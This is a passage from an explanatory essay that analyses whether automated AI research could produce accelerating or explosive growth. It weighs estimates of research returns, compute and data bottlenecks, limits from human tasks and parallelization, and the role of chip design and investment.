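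For other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of different authors who published papers on the subject. Because one growth rate isn't enough to determine r, they started with a very broad range of values and used the data to narrow it. Ho and Whitfill later applied a similar method to language models.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
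|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1, from the standard error |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | About 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

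Ho and Whitfill also made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their three central estimates all lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. The other two intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely on the same kind of model and on similar counts of authors or papers. A flaw in the method would affect nearly all of them.

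One of several possible flaws is that counts of papers leave out ideas from neighbouring fields. The "residual connections" in language models, for example, were inspired largely by work on computer vision. If the number of researchers left out has grown more slowly than the number counted, total effort has grown more slowly than it appears, and the true r is higher than estimated.

The growth of compute probably biases the estimates in the other direction. AI researchers had far more compute each year, and some of their discoveries were useful only because of it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If chips had not improved, the same researchers might have achieved much less.

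Most estimates of r also use training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two. Economists have tested the Jones model mainly on economies where researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An automated workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and the model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

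Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that does not depend on counting papers. They looked at OpenAI since late 2022 and estimated that its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models in general roughly tripled. They converted these into continuous growth rates and gave compute two thirds of the weight, based on its share of OpenAI's research budget:

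r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below 1, but it may be too low because it leaves out academic researchers, whose ideas OpenAI also uses and whose numbers have probably grown more slowly.

Forethought started from Erdil and colleagues' figures and adjusted them for what they leave out. Better post-training and other ways to improve a finished model might double r, and so might new capabilities that efficiency doesn't measure. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4, which Forethought cut to about 0.5 to 2 to account for compute staying fixed. Ho and Whitfill's simplest adjustment for fixed compute lowers r further and would put all their central estimates below 1. These adjustments rest mostly on judgement and are larger than the difference between 1 and most of the original estimates.

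If fixed compute is not a serious constraint, r seems more likely to be above 1 than below it, but the evidence is weak.

### Measuring the loop today

The condition r > 1 applies to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead try to measure whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration while people still do part of the work. Their condition has three terms:

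r × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

One estimate puts r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. This method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, which can be misleading. For the chess engine Stockfish, it gives an r of 2.4, almost three times Erdil and colleagues' more careful estimate.

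For the last term, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR used at Anthropic. They define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so each one-point rise in the index is the same proportional gain in capability. Across models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

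There is almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculated how large it would have to be. If we call it x, the condition is

1 × x × 6.5 > 1

so x has to be more than about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15 percent more productive.

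To see whether this is happening, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. If every point contributed equally, the gain per point was

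4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 percent. This is well below the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the 16 points to reach it.

Even 9 percent may be too high. The fourfold figure comes from the staff survey discussed above, which probably overstates the gain. Its respondents were also describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If labour and compute matter equally, as in Cotra's conversion, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which gives about 4 percent per point.

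But the threshold might be too high, because it depends on r, and estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate.

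The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been increasing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 and GPT-2 could do little useful research, so the improvement between them hardly mattered. When a model can already do most of a task, a similar improvement may let it take over the whole task.

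For example, suppose the first 12 of the 16 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average gain is still 9 percent per point, but it was 6 percent per point over the first 12 and 19 percent over the last four, so the loop would already have crossed the threshold. We don't know that this happened, but the fourfold total would be the same if it had.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal as long as a company keeps adding people and chips. At 9 percent per point, a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.56 percent to research effort. If growth in outside inputs alone would make A grow at a rate g, the total growth rate eventually becomes

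g / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3g

A loop this weak could therefore produce the doubling that METR found at Anthropic, but progress would gradually slow again if the company stopped adding people and chips.

### Full and partial automation

The two approaches can give different answers without contradicting each other. Chan and colleagues' example starts at full automation, so it doesn't show whether AI progress is accelerating now. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate covers the recent past, and the loop could become much stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

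We can compare them directly using the exponent c from Ho and Whitfill's version of the model, which measures how strongly research effort responds to algorithmic efficiency. Chan and colleagues assume c is 1. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, c is the product of the last two terms, or about 0.56 using the 9 percent estimate. Acceleration requires c to be more than 1/r. That threshold is 1 if r is 1, but only about 0.71 if r is 1.4, in which case the loop could cross it while people still did some of the research. This comparison is only approximate because the estimates of r don't all count the same inputs as research effort.

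Company accounts could provide a better estimate of the missing term. Cunningham and colleagues treat the AI workforce as inference compute multiplied by C^γ, where C is capability and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort to capability is γ times the share of that budget spent on inference.

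Older studies imply that γ is roughly 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, doubling training efficiency multiplies the effective number of AI researchers by about two to four, so Chan and colleagues' assumption that the number doubles looks reasonable or even cautious. But to reach the 15 percent threshold, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers, leaving at most half for human researchers and experiments.

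No developer publishes this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small, though it is growing quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at one percent or less, but OpenAI did not give the exact figure.

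## What can slow the loop: experiments, data, human tasks and waiting

A developer that runs millions of AI researchers will still need chips to test their ideas, data to train on, and people to do the tasks AI can't. It will also have to wait for training runs to finish. Any of these could slow progress even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

### Compute for experiments

If AI researchers become plentiful but chips do not, the speed of the loop depends heavily on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, meaning that more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage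 of one is hard to make up for with more of the other.

Suppose labour and compute start out equally important to a laboratory, which then gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute. The standard formula for the pace of research is

pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| σ | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50 times | No limit |
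| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | None | None |

When σ is below 1, no amount of labour can push the speed of progress past a certain limit, but that limit can be high. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2 (the σ = 0.83 row) and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress about 30 times faster. Such a bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after a burst of very fast progress.

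Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes.

But results from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour are perfect complements.

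The same purchases can produce both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a company responds by buying six times as much compute per researcher. Then σ is log(6)/log(2), or about 2.58. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown sixfold. An experiment near that size needs six times the compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, despite the threefold price rise, so σ is zero.

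The choice between the two versions matters a great deal because the condition for acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, fully automated research accelerates when r is above 1, as in the last section. If σ is exactly 1 and labour has a third of the weight, r must be above 3. If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

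Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on 27 observations, one per company per year, and on a good deal of guesswork about wages and chips. If the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, just on the side of complements.

The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant for a decade, and they warn that it could make their estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute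 in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent.

There is also a good argument that the effective compute for experiments would grow. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. This helps if experiments on older models are still informative, but not if researchers have to test ideas close to the size of the best current model, because the same improvements will have increased that model's effective size too. AI researchers might instead get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. If they could rely on tests a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many.

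Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could test how labour and compute affect progress by giving teams random amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Methods that need large training runs

Small tests are least useful for methods that help only at large scale, and some of the most important methods in AI seem to be like this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements, such as newer optimisers, from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain,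 and including others from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of different sizes with the LSTM, an older network design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times the LSTM's efficiency at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers increased efficiency 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data increased it another 3.7-fold. Together these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain they could account for, counting each doubling equally.

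They extrapolated a long way, since their largest network had only 29 million parameters. They also ran no experiments on training data, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. But the transformer's growing advantage shows up within the range they tested, so it doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

This could slow a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as efficiency gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. If research inputs triple every year, dividing the growth rates gives an r of about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 at the frontier. A developer that stopped buying chips would keep its existing clusters, so the lower figure is too low for it. But it could no longer benefit from methods that need even bigger runs, and it might not discover them, because they can look unremarkable in small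 tests.

However, developers may have found methods that suit large runs because that is what they were looking for. They expected more compute every year, so they had little reason to try to get more out of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much there is to find. Academics have had good reasons for years to look for methods that need little compute, and the measured gains at small scale are still modest.

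### Data

Some apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks most of it is. Developers have learned to filter the text they use for pretraining, and they spend heavily on material for post-training. Filtering probably gives a one-time gain, because a company can remove the junk from its data only once. Post-training data is easier to expand, especially where a computer can check the answers.

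Nobody then has to write example solutions, so the supply of training data depends mostly on compute. This works for mathematics and much of programming.

Much of AI research can also be checked, since a researcher can measure whether a new training method reduces a model's errors. But the check is an experiment that uses chips and may take weeks. Automatic checking can therefore replace a shortage of data with a shortage of compute.

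Some work has no quick, reliable check. A manager may not find out for years whether a research programme was worth starting, and even then people may disagree. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that AI performance on such tasks could level off even with unlimited compute. Existing data also leaves out a lot of what people know, including skills that are hard to put into words and the details of particular situations.

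AI systems can grade such work, but their grades are only as good as their judgement, which is often the skill the training is meant to improve. Anthropic found that Claude's judgement seems to improve more slowly than its success on open-ended tasks, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 days of that work but not the other 10. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of about five times. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days, a speed-up of ten times. Improving AI at those tasks can't make the project any faster than that, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

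In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a general model of research on the same idea. (The equation in the last section is from a different economist, Charles Jones.) In his main example, the pace of research is the harmonic mean of the output on each task, an average that the weakest tasks dominate. This is equivalent to a σ of 0.5 in the table above. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of fields, and the median was close to this value. But that study compared teams with different people, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of adding machines. Benjamin Jones also points out that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

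A laboratory can do better than Amdahl's law suggests if it moves resources to the tasks that people still do. In Benjamin Jones's model, when AI takes over 90 percent of the human tasks and becomes infinitely productive, the maximum speed-up is 225 times. A factor of 10 comes from leaving people with a tenth as many tasks, and another factor of 10 comes from putting ten times as many people on each remaining task. The last factor of 2.25 comes from the tasks that machines were already doing, which used a third of the budget and now cost nothing. But this assumes that ten times as many people can do the remaining tasks ten times as fast, which is often untrue. If AI takes over only a quarter of the human tasks, the maximum speed-up is 4 times.

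These ceilings assume that humans keep doing a fixed share of the work, but that share may keep falling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the vital factor is how fast it falls. He estimates this from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. If people still do 10 percent of the research, the next doubling cuts this to 4 percent and the one after to 1.6 percent. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 25 and then to about 60.

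AI has to do more work per unit of compute as well as take over more tasks, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover every task it takes over. Tadepalli derives a ratio for each kind of progress, and both ratios have to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without more chips or people.

| Kind of progress | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over more research tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
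| Doing more work per unit of compute | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of the simulations, so by these results human tasks are not the main obstacle.

I would be cautious about that conclusion if the remaining tasks are hard for reasons other than their length.

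METR's tasks take a person 16 hours at most, and choosing a research programme differs from them in more than length. If people keep certain tasks because AI has poor judgement, a longer time horizon may not be enough for AI to take them over. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so the 49 percent figure excludes those bottlenecks.

### Waiting for the next generation

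Each trip round the loop also takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades.

A model can't help build its successor until its own training is finished. The equation in the last section leaves out this delay. In it, progress is continuous, so every small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time if r stays above 1.

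Suppose each generation takes one month. The first makes AI twice as capable, the second multiplies that by 4, the third by 8, and the factor keeps doubling. After six months AI is 2^21, or about two million, times as capable. An exponential curve grows by the same factor every month, so AI's capability eventually overtakes any exponential. But capability never becomes infinite, because by any given date there have been a finite number of generations and each has added a finite amount.

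Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations happen before then, so the time each generation takes has to approach zero. It also has to shrink fast enough. If the first generation takes a month, the second half a month, the third a quarter of a month and so on, they all fit into two months, and capability would become infinite even if each generation added only the same small amount. If the generations instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month and so on, the total time grows without limit, so infinitely many generations can't happen by any fixed date.

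Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an agent rewriting its own tools, change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. He expects growth to speed up while the generation time falls, then perhaps settle into exponential growth at a much higher rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit.

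A minimum generation time matters well before progress becomes infinite. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks. If each new model needed months of pretraining, keeping up that pace would require several doublings per generation, or most of the gains would have to come from faster loops such as post-training. Progress could still be fast despite this limit. Research at a steady ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year.

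### Too many researchers at once

Adding researchers can't always shorten the wait. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

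The usual models include a weaker version of this problem. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make discoveries only a thousand times as fast. But with enough researchers, discoveries in these models can still come at any speed. Trammell instead proposes a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine the results.

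Better tools can raise the ceiling. If the tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition for acceleration still applies. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or progress may settle at a faster but steady rate. We can't tell from historical estimates of r which of these outcomes to expect, because no laboratory has had millions of researchers.

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could train more varied models, or make each model more capable instead of running more copies.

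There is little direct evidence on where the ceiling is. The closest comes from a METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents may have run out of ideas they could find, which is a different problem from having too many researchers at once. Trammell proposes giving teams of different sizes the same problem and amount of time, which would help separate the two.

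### Faster AI research without a faster economy

The loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own. Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds half as much to broad capabilities as it did the year before. AI research then speeds up, while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy keeps growing at the same pace.

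Computers can check many improvements to algorithms but can't check most paid work. So AI might advance very quickly in software and mathematics while improving slowly at jobs that depend on physical skill, personal trust or knowledge of a particular workplace.

If AI speeds up only some parts of AI development, the acceleration might also be short. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the cost of training falls only by half. Some processes are close to their limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

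So far the effects on the wider economy look small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Firms can take years to make use of a technology that already works, so these results don't show that AI's capabilities are narrow.

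Narrow progress could also turn into broad progress. An AI system working only to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning on the job. That would help with work that has little training data. Without such a discovery, a developer could have much better algorithms and still struggle to sell AI for most jobs, which would limit its effect on workers and the revenue it could spend on more chips.

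## How chips and investment strengthen the loop

The loop described so far assumes a fixed stock of chips. In practice, developers buy more chips every year, and each generation is better than the last. AI can strengthen both trends by helping engineers design better chips and by earning money to buy more. Either would ease the shortage of compute for experiments, but both depend on factories, building sites and investors, so they take effect more slowly than software improvements.

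### Machines that build machines

An economy that produces more can spend some of the extra output on more machines, but the extra output doesn't create more workers. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain why this difference matters so much once machines can do people's work.

If the number of workers is fixed and output has an elasticity of one third with respect to machines, doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a gain of 26 percent. The economy then has twice as many machines to maintain and replace but only 26 percent more output, so adding machines soon stops being worthwhile and long-run growth has to come from better technology. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output, which would provide the resources for the next doubling.

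The simplest version is

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B measure how productive each is. We can think of A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays the same, the machines multiply exponentially. If research also raises A, growth accelerates, and the machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

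Automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Trammell and Korinek are less sure that automating research alone would do so.

Natural resources can slow this loop, because machines can't build more land. Suppose 5 percent of income goes to land and other fixed resources, and output has an elasticity of 0.95 with respect to everything else. Steady growth is then 1/0.05 = 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when machines have an elasticity of one third. Technology that improves by 1 percent a year would support growth of 20 percent instead of 1.5 percent. If nothing can replace the scarce resource, it eventually stops growth, but Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off. Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources today, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that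 reaches the Earth.

### AI in chip design

AI already speeds up chip design. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI used its models to help develop Jalapeño, its first custom chip for inference, and halved the usual development time. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had also improved circuits used in Jalapeño and that it was applying the same approach to hardware from the chipmaker AMD.

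The start-up Architect Labs has gone further. Two people wrote a specification for an AI chip named Redwood, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. But Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Redwood so far runs only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like a new design.

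If a new chip takes two years to design and another two to manufacture and install in large numbers, halving the design time cuts the total by only a quarter, from four years to three. For hardware to keep up with software, AI would have to speed up manufacturing and construction too.

### The condition for explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete model of these loops. Anton Korinek, one of the four economists who wrote it, now works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.

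Their model covers software research, hardware research, general research that makes the whole economy more productive, and the production of goods and services. In each sector, AI does a share of the tasks that people used to do. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how good the chips are and how many chips the economy has bought.

Suppose AI labour increases by 1 percent. If AI does a tenth of the tasks in hardware research, research effort there rises by 0.1 percent, which eventually leads to better chips. The same happens in software. General research and production raise output, and the economy spends part of that on more chips. Growth becomes explosive if all these effects together add more than another 1 percent to AI labour. The condition is

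(r_S × f_S) + (r_H × f_H) + (r_G × f_G / labour share) + f_Y > 1

where f is the share of tasks that AI does and r is the returns to research effort. The letters stand for software, hardware, general research and production (Y).

Davidson and colleagues use β values of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. They assume that λ is 1, so r is 1/β.

| Sector | β | r | Weight in the condition, if the labour share is 60 percent |
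|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Production | – | – | 1 |

The labour share appears because a more productive economy also accumulates more ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles. With a labour share of 60 percent, a 1 percent gain in productivity eventually raises output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 percent, so the weight of general research is divided by 0.6. AI in production affects output only through the 60 percent that used to go to labour, so its weight is both multiplied and divided by 0.6, which leaves 1.

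If AI does the same share of tasks, f, in every sector, the condition for explosive growth is 7.54 × f > 1, which is met once AI does about 13 percent of tasks. The threshold is about 17 percent if AI works only in software and hardware research, and 20 percent if it works only in hardware research. If AI works only in software research, even complete automation only just reaches the threshold.

Hardware matters so much because chips have improved quickly relative to the effort that went into them. With an r of 5, a field improves by 35 percent a year when its research effort grows by 7 percent a year. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economists' own summary, describes a task in hardware research as about ten times as important as one in production, but the values above imply that it is five times as important.

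The low thresholds depend heavily on this one estimate, which comes from decades when chipmakers kept shrinking transistors. They can't do that forever, so the next table shows how the thresholds change if chips become harder to improve.

| β for hardware | All sectors | Software and hardware research | Hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
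| 1.0 | 28% | 50% | 100% |

Growth also rises well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double the economy's steady growth rate. The effect starts small and then increases sharply because each round of feedback adds to the next.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years, a result economists call a singularity.

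Such a small amount of automation elsewhere makes a difference because software research alone contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the condition, exactly the threshold. The other sectors add 0.05 × (5 + 0.54 + 1), or about 0.33, for a total of 1.33. The total would therefore stay above the threshold even if returns in software were somewhat worse. If r for software were 0.75, the software loop alone would fade, but the total would still be 1.08. If r were 0.6, the total would be 0.93, and growth would not explode.

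Davidson and colleagues note that output might take many decades to diverge if the feedback total is just above 1. The six-year result also assumes that AI does all software research, which no developer has achieved, and it leaves out bottlenecks.

### When tasks cannot replace one another

The model's most important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1, so more AI labour on some tasks can always make up for a shortage of people on the others.

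Suppose AI does 13 percent of the tasks in a sector, and AI labour increases a millionfold. If σ is 1, the sector's output rises by a factor of 1,000,000^0.13, or about 6. If σ is 0.5, as in Benjamin Jones's model of research, output cannot rise by more than 15 percent, because the other 87 percent of tasks still depend on people.

This is the main objection that Charles Jones, whose equation the software models use, and Christopher Tonetti raise in their 2026 paper on how "weak links" "tame the growth explosion". As Davidson and colleagues describe the argument, once there are many AI workers, a given percentage increase in their number raises output by a smaller percentage, so the growth that AI causes gradually fades. The dispute is therefore over σ. The objection applies even if software and hardware research have high returns and AI does a large share of the tasks.

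In the example with σ at 0.5, the loop would weaken quickly as AI labour grows. At first, 1 percent more AI labour adds 0.13 percent to output. After AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1 percent adds only about 0.015 percent. A loop that started at the threshold would by then have lost almost nine tenths of its strength.

Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the example, AI would have to do about 32 percent of tasks after the tenfold increase to keep the elasticity at 0.13, assuming workers move to the remaining tasks. After a hundredfold increase, it would have to do about 60 percent. So with bottlenecks there is no fixed threshold like 13 percent, and explosive growth depends on whether automation spreads as fast as AI labour grows. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that this is possible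 in AI research, but there is much less evidence for the rest of the economy.

Other sceptics doubt that automation will spread so fast. In *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, expected modest gains over the next decade. It hoped that AI would help raise US productivity growth, which averaged 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged 1.6 percent since then. In the model's terms, this is mostly a prediction that the share of tasks AI does will rise slowly, and it doesn't cover what would happen if that share rose quickly.

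### Who is paying for the chips

The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, growing about 3.3-fold each year, according to Epoch AI figures that Davidson and colleagues cite.

Developers' revenue has grown even faster. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. OpenAI's revenue grew more steadily, at three- to fourfold a year.

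Todd also noticed the price of renting AI chips had risen 30 percent in four months, after years of falling by about 30 percent a year. We'd expect this if the value of AI work were growing faster than the supply of chips. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent, and Todd estimated that it could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could do everything a remote worker paid $50 an hour does, the chip would be worth far more than $2 an hour.

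Higher prices encourage companies to build more data centres, but each dollar then buys less compute. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), found that demand from AI had been pushing up prices for two years and that the costs were now reaching consumer electronics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concluded that the effects on prices were large enough to raise overall inflation.

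AI revenue does not yet pay for the buildout. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier. The total is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and loans to separate companies that own the data centres.

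The investment loop in the model starts with higher output, part of which pays for more chips. Investors are already paying for many chips because they expect higher output later, and if they are right, the loop starts sooner. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that the investment projected through 2027 makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. They warn that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow in line with their spending.

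Spending can't keep doubling for long. Data centres and their equipment already take up about 2.5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). If that share doubled every year, it would reach 20 percent in three years. Van Nieuwerburgh projects much slower growth, with spending averaging 3.6 percent of GDP between 2025 and 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total. On that path, compute could keep growing rapidly only if the hardware loop made chips improve much faster or the investment loop made the economy grow much faster.

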